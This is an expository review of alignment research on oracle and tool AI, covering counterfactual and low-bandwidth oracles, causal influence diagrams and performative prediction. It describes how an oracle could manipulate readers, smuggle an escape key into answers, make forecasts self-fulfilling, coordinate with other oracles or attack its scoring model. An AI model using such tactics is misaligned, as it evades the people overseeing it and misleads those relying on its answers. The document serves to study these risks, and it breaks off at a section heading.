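# Research on oracles, myopia and partial agency, 2014–2023, and what it left to Scientist AI

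## Oracles, tools and agents, and the case against question-answering AI

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The idea appeals to people who fear that a machine more capable than any human might pursue goals its designers got wrong. Much of that danger seems to disappear if the machine only tells people things. Between about 2014 and 2023, though, most researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend) thought oracles unsafe, uncompetitive or both, and only a few people kept studying them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since taken up a closely related project with colleagues, called Scientist AI. They want to build a predictor that estimates how probable statements are and pursues no goals of its own.

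The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place. His everyday example was the pocket calculator, which answers arithmetic questions better than any person and does nothing else. Katja Grace (2014) records this example in *Superintelligence 15*, part of her reading group on his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

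A tool AI produces information for people to use and does not pursue goals itself. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent chooses its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense because it turns the wheel to get closer to its destination.

These definitions overlap. "Oracle" describes what a system can do, while "tool AI" describes how it produces its output. The calculator is both. An oracle can also be an agent, if it has goals and chooses each answer for its effect on what the reader does next. Bostrom allowed for both kinds of oracle, and most of the worry about question-answering AI is about oracles that are secretly or accidentally agents.

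### The proposals of 2012

In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A companion paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where they then worked, is *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which gives reasons to pursue the design even though they did not consider it safe. One is that a physical box closes off every escape route except persuasion. Another is that people with different values could agree on an oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, but they could all accept an oracle specified to stay in the box and answer accurately. A specification without anyone's values in it should also be much shorter, and so easier to get right.

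The weak point here is the word "accurately", because an oracle can choose among several accurate answers based on what each will make people do. The institute's researchers knew this, and they concluded only that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AI, which means oracles could still be dangerous if general AI is very dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that they had started from the wrong picture. He made his case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a forum user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The oracle of the earlier discussions was either a hostile system in a cage or a system with a carefully built desire to be helpful. Karnofsky's tool AI had no desires at all. He separated the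 two designs by their instructions:

- A tool AI calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. It then displays A to the user, along with A's likely consequences and other actions that scored well.
- An agent performs the same calculation and then carries out A.

Since the calculation is identical, a programmer who can separate it from the execution can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud on television but could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He answered the worry that a system must act to gather data by saying that a tool treats D as fixed and, if more data would help,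 can report this with the reason. He was less confident that intelligence in general, and not only existing software, involves scoring the options as a distinct step before acting.

One reader of the repost noticed an ambiguity that mattered a good deal later. The calculation needs a function that predicts the outcome of each action A, but that function could predict either what happens if people carry out A or what happens if the program outputs A. In the second case, the program ranks its possible outputs by their effects on the world, including effects that come from influencing the people who read them. That makes it an agent by the definition above, even though nobody wrote an "execute" step.

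### Objections about safety

The oldest objection is that an oracle can manipulate people through its answers. As evidence, the Oxford researchers cited role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. The gatekeeper kept $10 by refusing. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Five games for small stakes prove little about real security, but the researchers argued that a superhuman system would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. It also would not need to ask for release, because it could instead supply a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

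Their countermeasures help only partly. Restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows down an attempt at persuasion, but the content of the answers can still push events in a chosen direction. They also proposed that people ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively check a thousand randomly chosen answers to get a fair estimate of how far to trust the rest. The sample must be chosen after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently. (The counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, uses chance in a related way.) This method excludes the questions on which an oracle is most valuable, those that people cannot solve themselves.

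All of this assumes that the oracle has some purpose that manipulating people would serve, which Karnofsky denied of a tool. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued against him that nobody knows how to build a safe planner that only advises. He listed four things Karnofsky had left unexplained about the imagined "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across all fields): how it understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds good plans without trying every possible one, and how it explains the plan it chooses.

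The plan a system returns depends on its search algorithm as well as its stated aim, because no system can examine every plan for, say, curing a disease. It will return whichever good-scoring plan its method finds easy to reach. Explaining the plan to people is harder still. Suppose the system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as claimed. The designers might then require plans that people can understand, but the system would then be choosing explanations by their effect on a human mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system reports that death is near and certain because it predicts that the patient will respond by suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. Scoring the system on good outcomes instead could favour a falsehood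 that leads people to whatever it classes as good. Yudkowsky dismissed the instruction "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" as "just more English" because it does not specify an algorithm.

Yudkowsky conceded that an advisory planner might turn out to be the best design, so he was not claiming that tool AI is impossible. But he did show that the step "display the result to the user" can include a second optimisation, over how the output influences the user. Google Maps avoids this problem because fixed code draws the map, without searching for the drawing that will best influence the driver. It is unresolved whether fixed code can also explain a plan that no human could have devised.

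Yudkowsky also made a broader argument in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Grace quotes at length. He called a powerful optimiser with alien values frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions", because a system needs goals just to decide how to think, that is, which knowledge to acquire and which of countless possible answers to choose. Karnofsky found this vague, which is a fair criticism, since a route planner also picks one answer out of countless possibilities. Bostrom's view was closer to Yudkowsky's. Readers of his tool-AI chapter, commenting on *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, understood him to mean that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal, whatever its designers intended.

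Bostrom's most distinctive objection is that an oracle may gain by making the world easier to predict. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarises the point from *Superintelligence* that questions become easier if the oracle simplifies or controls what it has to forecast, or steers its users towards easy questions. For example, an oracle might forecast the price of wheat every month and score points for accuracy. A calm market is easier to forecast, so if the wording of one month's answer can calm the market, the calming answer earns more points over the year than a plainer answer that is equally accurate that month.

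This objection is stronger than the story of the cunning prisoner because it doesn't require a hostile goal. Accuracy, which everyone agreed to ask of an oracle, gives it a motive to choose answers that make the world easier to predict. Bostrom argued from first principles and had no experiment to support him, but his argument shows that a designer would have to intervene in the link between the answer's effects and the oracle's score. The danger begins when a system selects its answers for such effects, and merely having an effect is not enough. Drivers follow Google Maps, and Gwern notes that critics regularly blame it for worsening traffic in places such as Los Angeles, but the software does not pick routes in order to make traffic predictable.

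(Bostrom also warned of misuse: an owner can put harmful questions to an oracle that works perfectly. No change to the oracle's motives touches that problem.)

### The objection from competition

Gwern's own argument was that agents will outperform tool AIs and that customers will prefer them. It would stand even if every safety problem were solved.

Part of the argument is economic. A human who approves each step becomes the bottleneck as everything else speeds up. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can never make the whole system more than twice as fast. Something similar happened in chess tournaments where people played with computer help. The humans at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the machine's suggestions, and by around 2007 were losing games through their own mistakes. People also want to get to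 their destination rather than just receive driving directions.

The other part of the argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives data. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so reduce itself to a tool. The proof is sound on its assumptions, which include enough data for the agent to learn when acting does not help, but it does not show whether the agent's advantage is large or zero. It also measures only performance, so it does not settle the choice for a buyer who would accept a slower system in exchange for a safer one. Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure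 to adopt them.

The objections about manipulation, the unsafe adviser and the more predictable world are all reasons to think an oracle could do harm, and later research mainly tried to answer them. Gwern's objection is a reason to think people would not use an oracle even if it were harmless, so a better training method does not refute it.

In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve Byrnes (2019) tried to answer Gwern, while professing low confidence. He mainly argued that agents have the same coordination problem as oracles. Someone who builds an agent that avoids drastic side effects will always face a rival whose agent accepts them and gets more done. Since society must eventually agree not to build the more powerful and less safe version, he argued, it might as well stop at oracles. He also thought an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep. An outside auditor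 has some chance of checking the rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen", whereas "sufficiently low impact" is a matter of degree. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to delete the restraints from an existing agent. And if an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to design a better successor.

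Byrnes assumed that someone had already built an honest, non-manipulative oracle, and he acknowledged this when a commenter objected that building one was the hard part. Another commenter doubted the bright line itself, because a human who stays formally in charge may make little difference in practice. Byrnes shows that Gwern's problem is not unique to oracles, but this leaves open whether anyone can solve it, a question Scientist AI still faces in 2026. In 2022 Byrnes added a note at the top of the post saying that it has some errors and is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

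### What training rewards

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about programs written by hand. Later research was mostly about systems that learn, so researchers studied which behaviour a training procedure encourages, and they used basic terms from machine learning.

A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to a system's output, with higher numbers for better results. For a forecasting oracle, it might measure how close the forecast came to what happened. Training favours any behaviour that raises the number, whether or not the designers intended it.

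An episode is the stretch of activity over which the procedure adds up the reward. In chess it is usually one game. For an oracle it could be a single question or a year of questions. The choice matters in the wheat example, where calming the market this month to make next month's forecast easier increases the total reward only if both months fall in the same episode.

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. It repeatedly changes these values slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so nobody can tell from the code whether it pursues a goal. A participant in the reading group said the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had persuaded him that people might try to write a program without a goal and fail, which would be a strange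 bug in ordinary software but a plausible one under gradient descent.

Three lines of research followed from this. Researchers working on counterfactual oracles tried to remove the incentive to influence readers by rewarding an answer only when nobody had seen it. Those studying partial agency asked whether a system could optimise through some of the ways its output affects the result and ignore the others. Those studying myopia looked for systems that optimise only for the present answer or episode.

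## Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

A counterfactual oracle can earn reward only for answers that nobody reads, and chance decides which answers those are. Stuart Armstrong, one of the Oxford researchers who reviewed oracle designs in 2012, worked out the idea with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The paper also presents the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers.

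Armstrong assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some argument would persuade its user, Alice, to let it out of its box. Since nobody knows what such an argument would look like, he used a secret key to represent it. An eavesdropper called Eve sees every message Alice sees, and if Eve ever learns the key, the oracle receives the maximum reward. The designer can keep the key out of the answers by using either a counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing by sending it, or a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers are too short to contain it.

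### The erasure procedure

A counterfactual oracle answers a question in five steps:

1. Alice specifies a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as the price of wheat on 1 March.
2. The oracle produces a number, o. Nobody sees it yet, but the system stores a copy.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. This is the erasure event, E, and it has a low probability.
4. If no erasure happens, the oracle immediately receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. The operators shut it down, and only then does Alice read the answer.
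5. If an erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until 1 March, records the price, compares it with o and pays the reward. Then the episode ends.

Alice therefore gets an answer nearly every time she asks. Suppose the oracle hides the key in one of its answers. If Alice reads the answer, Eve learns the key, but the oracle's reward for the episode is already fixed at zero. If an erasure keeps anyone from reading the answer, Eve learns nothing. The oracle earns no extra reward for including the key in either case.

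This argument works only if the oracle maximises reward within a single episode. An oracle that also valued reward in later episodes could use its current answer to get itself released and collect the reward later. Armstrong stipulated that the reward stops at the end of the episode, but did not show how to train a system that respects this limit. Researchers studying myopia later worked on that problem.

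Armstrong also required Alice to wait until the question has resolved before asking it again. The oracle forecasts the world in which its answer is erased, and that world includes whatever Alice does next. If she asks again after an erasure and acts on the second answer, the first answer becomes a forecast of a world that an oracle has influenced.

### Why the best answer is the unread expectation

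The automatic system needs a formula for the reward, and the wrong one would encourage misreporting even if the oracle had nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Armstrong used a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the forecaster reports its true expectation.

A common example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose wheat will cost either 200 or 240, with equal probability. A forecast of 220 is off by 20 either way, so it scores −400. A forecast of 240 scores 0 half the time and −1,600 the other half, for an average of −800. The best average score comes from forecasting 220, the expected price. Other natural penalties lack this property. With the absolute error, for example, the median scores best, and it can be far from the expectation when a few outcomes are extreme.

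Armstrong gave a general recipe too. Take any smooth function g that curves strictly upwards and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

This score is the height at F of the tangent to the curve g at o. Its average over the possible values of F is the height of that tangent at the expected value of F. A tangent to an upward-curving function lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the average score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Choosing g(o) = o² gives F² − (F − o)², which is the negative squared error plus F², a term the oracle cannot affect.

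The full reward adds one factor:

R = I_E · S(F, o).

I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The average reward for an answer o is then the probability of erasure multiplied by the average score in the cases where erasure happens. The random device fixes the probability, which scales the reward for every answer equally and so makes no difference to which answer is best. And since nobody reads an erased answer, F has the same distribution in those cases whatever o is. The scoring rule therefore selects

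o = E(F | E),

where the first E means "expected value of" and the second is the erasure event. In words, the best answer is the value F would be expected to take if nobody read the answer.

Without the factor I_E, the oracle's answer o would affect the world over which its score is averaged, so the oracle could raise its score by changing the world as well as by describing it.

The method also covers yes-or-no questions. If F is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the event's probability. Alice can ask many questions under a single erasure event by adding up the scores of the answers, so the length of the oracle's output has no fixed limit.

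### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tried the design on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. Their profits varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, and the average profit fell by 1 from each letter to the next. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it had to predict the profit of a randomly chosen company. If people read the prediction, the actual profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction.

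Take a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. The table applies Armstrong's rule to three possible predictions.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Error | Profit if people read it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle should answer 6. If people read that answer, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. Armstrong remarked that the oracle can never correctly predict such a company's final profit once people know the prediction, unless the profit is zero. That is true of an oracle that reports the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast, but a prediction of 10.5 would come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A prediction that remains correct after it is announced is called a fixed point. An oracle rewarded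 for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have a reason to move towards 10.5, although 4.5 of that profit would exist only because people had read the forecast.

Armstrong updated the network only after erasures. Its error on erased questions fell as training went on, while its error on published answers fell to a minimum and stayed there. The rule for profits explains both results. Training can remove all the error on erased questions except that caused by random variation in profits. But when the network correctly predicts that profit will be u if nobody reads its answer, publishing that answer makes the actual profit 1.3u, and further training cannot close the 0.3u gap. The error on published answers was lower at first because publishing the untrained network's arbitrary guesses pulled profits towards them.

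The experiment confirms that a network trained only on cases where its answer was erased learns to predict the value that occurs when nobody reads the answer. But a network this small cannot plan or persuade anyone, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a highly capable system trained in the same way would try to influence its readers.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward in the real world, where people read its answer. It is safe because its message is short. Alice writes a list of answers she judges safe, the oracle picks one, and she rewards it according to what happens before the episode ends. For a list of companies, for example, she can base the reward on how the oracle's choice ranks in the stock market at the end of the year, from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

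The list has to be short compared with the number of possible keys. A key of six binary digits has 64 possible values, and in Armstrong's example Alice stays safe by allowing fewer than 32 answers. Nobody knows how long a dangerous message must be, so the safe length of the list is a guess. Armstrong thought a very short message might be enough if the box had a software flaw, but a very long one might be necessary if the oracle had to convince a large group of sceptics who each held a veto.

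The reward again has to stop at the end of the episode, or the oracle could send part of the key now and the rest later.

People read the answer, and reading it can still cause it to come true. Armstrong recommended "top-answer-preserving" questions, where the answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle stays silent still has the highest expected reward after the oracle announces it. The worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely because the oracle names it.

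A second version of the company experiment includes a case of this kind. The network saw 14 of the 26 companies and had to pick the most profitable one. In one condition, companies A, C, E and so on gained 10 in profit when the network picked them, and companies B, D, F and so on lost 10. Suppose B is slightly ahead of C, with the rest further behind. If the network names B, B's profit falls below C's and the answer is wrong, but if it names C, C moves into first place and the answer is right. An accurate oracle would therefore name C, which would have come second if the oracle had said nothing.

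An advantage of this design over the counterfactual oracle is that a person can judge the result. Suppose Alice has a list of a thousand research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She can fund the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle if she thinks its choice did better. She doesn't have to define "better" as long as the oracle can predict how she will judge.

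Several short answers can together carry as much information as a long one. In Armstrong's example, Alice faces a hundred doors, one with a prize behind it and the rest with traps, and the key is again six binary digits long. A single answer naming one of the hundred doors could carry the whole key, so she asks one oracle for the first digit of the door number and another for the second. Each oracle has only ten possible answers, enough to carry three binary digits but not six. But Alice cannot open a door, and so cannot reward either oracle, until she has both answers, and by then Eve has seen both halves of the key. The oracles don't need to communicate to coordinate this, because each can work out that the other would benefit from the same plan.

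Armstrong's remedy is to finish rewarding one oracle before consulting the next. If the hundred doors were arranged as ten doors with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door confirmed the choice, Alice could check and reward the first answer on its own. Many hard questions cannot be divided into steps that people can check separately.

### Diagrams of incentive and ability

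Researchers at DeepMind reached the same conclusion about counterfactual oracles by a different method. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out a system's incentives from a diagram. The diagram has a node for each relevant quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity influences another. It marks which nodes are the system's decisions and which are the rewards it maximises.

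They defined an intervention incentive on a quantity as a situation in which the system could get a higher expected reward if it were able to control that quantity. They then proved a simple test. First delete the arrows that bring the decision information it has no use for. If a chain of arrows still leads from the quantity to the reward, the diagram allows such an incentive, and if no chain is left, the incentive is impossible. (Whether an allowed incentive is present in a given case depends on the actual numbers.)

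In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. This gives the system the ability to influence the world. Another arrow runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer was correct, and this gives the system an incentive to use that influence. For example, a respected system might predict that a company will go bankrupt within a week, causing investors to lose confidence and the company to fail. The system is then rewarded for a correct answer.

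The counterfactual oracle never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world through its answer. A biased coin puts it into one of two modes. In "read mode", people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. In "reward mode", the reward depends on the world, which gives the oracle an incentive to influence it, but it can't because nobody reads the answer.

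*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same design as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the effects of people reading the answer cannot change it.

The diagrams make Armstrong's assumptions easy to check, because readers can look for missing arrows. For example, if engineers can see erased answers in a log file, the reward-mode diagram needs its arrow from the answer to the world back. But the diagrams represent the system as an agent that knows its situation and maximises the stated reward. Everitt and colleagues warned that this leaves out problems such as limited rationality and inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

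### Versions without rewards or real erasures

Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward function, or whether a system that just predicts the next observation in a sequence would be enough. Armstrong agreed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that a predictor would be enough. When an erasure happens, a special signal enters the sequence. For every prediction, the predictor assumes that this signal has just appeared and gives its best guess about what comes next. As long as no information leaks out of the box, the next observation after an erasure does not depend on the prediction.

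With this version, Alice can also roughly measure how much a forecast would influence its subject by comparing the prediction made with the erasure signal to the one made without it. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5, so 4.5 of the second forecast depends on its own announcement.

Armstrong extended the idea to systems that act in the world and should ignore certain effects of their actions. Suppose people can press a stop button, and the designers don't want the system to influence whether they press it. Call the state of the button b and choose a harmless default action â. The system then picks the action a with the highest value of

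Σ P(b | â) · E(S | b, a),

where S is its score and the sum runs over the possible states of the button. The probability of each state comes from the default action, and only the rest of the calculation uses the action under consideration. An action that would stop people from reaching the button therefore gains nothing by doing so. The oracle is the special case in which b is whether people read the prediction.

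Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) connected the design to ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a system trains on questions paired with correct answers, and "online" means that training continues while people use the system. An erasure then amounts to randomly selecting a question as a training example. Dai pointed out that Christiano had already described the same procedure under the name "counterfactual oversight", applied to systems that imitate people. On this view, the design needs no exotic technology. Its distinctive rule is that nobody may see the system's output on a training question until the episode is over.

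All of these versions erase some answers before anyone can read them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposed a way to avoid this. His oracle learns a model of the real world, then edits it so that the people in the model always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the edited model and shows that answer to real people, so no real answers are erased. But this leaves the oracle with no records of real blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggested, but did not test, using occasions when people had received the answer to an unrelated question, since that would tell them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. His oracle depends on extrapolating well to a situation that never occurs, whereas Armstrong's erasures provide direct evidence about it.

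### What to ask a counterfactual oracle

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is most useful as a warning. Holtman observed that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove false, because they intend to prevent the disasters. Other uses are less obvious, and in 2019 Armstrong posted *Contest* on LessWrong, offering prizes for suggestions.

The most influential entries came from Dai. He proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. If an erasure happens, people carry on writing, and an automatic system compares the oracle's text with the posts that received the most votes. If no erasure happens, researchers can read today what they would otherwise have produced months later. Dai argued that this would be fairly safe because the output would resemble what people would have written anyway.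 He suggested the same method for newspapers and scientific journals. Armstrong gave Dai the prize for this type of oracle, and wrote in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that the best entries shared the idea of having the oracle tell people what they would have achieved had they done the work.

Dai's proposal avoids the restriction to simple numerical questions, because the oracle only has to predict people, and the people supply the judgement. It also limits the oracle to roughly what those people could have done themselves in the time available. Dai noticed that a forecast of the news would miss any disaster severe enough to destroy the oracle's scoring system, so a forecast that showed no disaster could be falsely reassuring.

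Another of his entries showed how little must be added to an oracle to make an agent. The oracle predicts which action a committee of people would recommend, and a machine immediately carries out that action. The oracle still has no goals, but the combined system acts in the world, and the committee can use it to build several kinds of very capable agent.

Most entries for low-bandwidth oracles used the oracle to tell people where to look. Dai suggested having it name a location where investigators would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, or a line of code with the most serious bug, and rewarding it according to what they found. William_S proposed a use in safety research, in which people list possible objections to a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one objection, a second is picked at random, and researchers spend equal time on both. The oracle is rewarded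 if its choice proves more useful.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, tried to extend the method to questions that people could not answer unaided. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automatic system would compare the two answers. Dai worried that the oracle might use its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when erasures had hidden every smaller answer as well, but Dai replied that people would then have to do all the work themselves, and the number of questions grows exponentially. Another commenter found that the method could also fail if the oracle answered every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument. Whenever the argument persuaded the person, the two answers would match perfectly.

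Christiano objected that both sides were asking which behaviour would earn a high reward and assuming that the trained system would behave that way. He wanted arguments about which system the training procedure would select. His criticism also applies to Armstrong's proof, which shows what the best answer is for a system that maximises R but does not show that training will produce such a system.

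A contributor called cousin_it had suggested that people promise to write a helpful message to their past selves if an erasure happens, and ask the oracle to predict it. The same contributor pointed out the most serious flaw. Suppose that after an erasure a hostile AI takes over within the week and writes the message instead. An oracle working correctly would predict the hostile message, and people in the world without an erasure would read it. If each message can include a prediction of a later one, an AI from decades ahead could send a message to the present. A partial remedy is to stop using a week-long oracle for a week after any of its erasures, which breaks the chain but still lets an AI send a message back one step. Dai added that the hostile AI would have to be willing to use resources in its own world to benefit a world where the erasure never happened.

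Here the oracle has no motive to influence people and manipulates nobody, but an accurate answer can still be unsafe to read if the forecast includes text by someone else who wants to influence them.

### Checking, scoring and learning

Armstrong's proof depends on conditions that get harder to meet as the questions become more valuable. A machine must be able to measure the correct answer within a reasonable time, as it can with the price of wheat. Everitt and colleagues gave the contrasting example of the best policy for a healthy climate in a hundred years, where the result would come a century too late to prevent the harm from following bad advice. Alice could supply a judgement herself after an erasure, but she would have to be dispassionate and not see the prediction.

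The scorer also has to resist manipulation, because during an erasure it is the only thing that reads the answer. A scorer that just subtracts one number from another gives the oracle little to exploit. But judging how similar two long essays are probably requires another machine-learning model, and such models make mistakes that a capable oracle could find. Dai acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model, and suggested falling back on a simpler measure of similarity. A simpler measure would be harder to fool but would miss more of what makes an essay good.

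Finally, the oracle learns only from erased cases. If one answer in a thousand is erased, it takes a thousand questions to produce one new training example. More frequent erasures speed up learning but withhold more answers, including answers to urgent questions. The operators must accept those losses every time, because if they read a hidden answer to an important question, the oracle can earn reward for an answer that someone has read, and its incentive to influence the reader returns.

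## Predictions that change the outcome

A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but people read the forecasts they ask for, and if they act on one, it can change the event it describes. Researchers call this performative prediction. A forecast that stays correct once announced is called a fixed point. The question about the company in Armstrong's example had only one fixed point, but other questions can have several.

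*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect her funding and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1 makes the true probability of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 also makes it 0.8, but announcing a number slightly above or below 0.8 makes the true probability even further from 0.8. All three answers are honest, so requiring honesty does not determine which one the oracle should give.

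A scoring rule does settle it, or nearly. Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the startup succeeds and p² if it fails. At a fixed point p, success really does have probability p, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected squared error is 0.09 for an announcement of 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. An oracle free to choose among these fixed points would avoid 0.8, where the outcome is hardest to predict. It would have no preference between 0.1, where failure is likely, and 0.9, where success is likely, even though the difference matters to the founder.

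The predictor could score even better by making dishonest forecasts. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react, announcing 0 lowers the probability of success to 0.05, and announcing 1 raises it to 0.95. The expected penalty is 0.05 in both cases, which is lower than for any other announcement. The best-scoring forecasts therefore present failure or success as certain when the forecast outcome has a probability of only 0.95.

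Social scientists debated this problem long before anyone proposed an oracle. The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. For a single probability, a graph of the resulting probability against the announced one shows why. The curve cannot start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. It may meet the diagonal three times, as it does for the startup. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for the same problem in machine learning, where using a model can change the data later used to judge it.

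### Hiding one answer among many

Under the erasure design, the oracle cannot choose among fixed points, because the event has only one probability if nobody reads a forecast. But this works only if people cannot get a similar forecast elsewhere.

Suppose a bank has a 0.3 probability of suffering a run if nobody publishes a forecast. If depositors read a forecast p, the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p, so a forecast of 0 calms them and a forecast of 1 frightens them. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A lone counterfactual oracle should answer 0.3, because it is scored only when nobody reads its forecast.

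Suppose an erasure hides this answer, and the bank's managers break Armstrong's rule against asking again by turning to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) explain the problem with this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of the paper that introduced the design. Let F be the outcome, and E₁ and E₂ the erasures of the two answers. The managers want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the probability of a run if both answers stay hidden. But the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), which takes into account that people will probably read the second answer. The second oracle answers 0.3, and when depositors read this, the probability of a run rises to 0.35. If we ignore the small chance of a second erasure, a first oracle that foresees this answers 0.35. If the managers would turn to a third oracle after a second erasure, the first should answer 0.375. Each additional oracle moves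 the first answer half of the remaining distance towards 0.4.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) that the same thing can happen with one oracle. When an erasure hides an answer, operators who want every question answered will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The oracle then trains on outcomes that its later answers have influenced.

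Hudson and Treutlein also described a case in which both operators follow the erasure procedure. OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, and each oracle predicts what will happen if its own forecast stays hidden but people can read the other company's. If the same setup is applied to the bank example and depositors react to whichever forecast they can see, the two forecasts x and y satisfy x = 0.2 + 0.5y and y = 0.2 + 0.5x. The only solution is x = y = 0.4, so both oracles report the fixed point that the design was supposed to avoid. In the startup example, both oracles could settle on 0.1, on 0.8 or on 0.9, and the erasure procedure doesn't determine which.

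They argued that two oracles that predict each other use their computing power to search for fixed points. One oracle predicts the other's forecast, works out the consequences and revises its own, and this continues until the forecasts stop changing or the computation runs out. More oracles make the chain longer. A single oracle could start such a chain if it had to forecast a world in which it did not exist, because people with an important question would probably build another oracle to answer it.

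An oracle could avoid this by forecasting a world where nobody has an oracle or can build one, but no training data come from such a world. What would count as an oracle there is also unclear, since trading programs and human analysts make influential forecasts too. Hudson and Treutlein suggested forecasting what would happen if people instead read the output of a simple substitute that always gives the same probabilities. With a substitute that always answers 0.3, the forecast for the bank would be 0.35. This gives a single answer about a world close to the real one, but the answer depends on the choice of substitute.

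### What scoring rules can achieve

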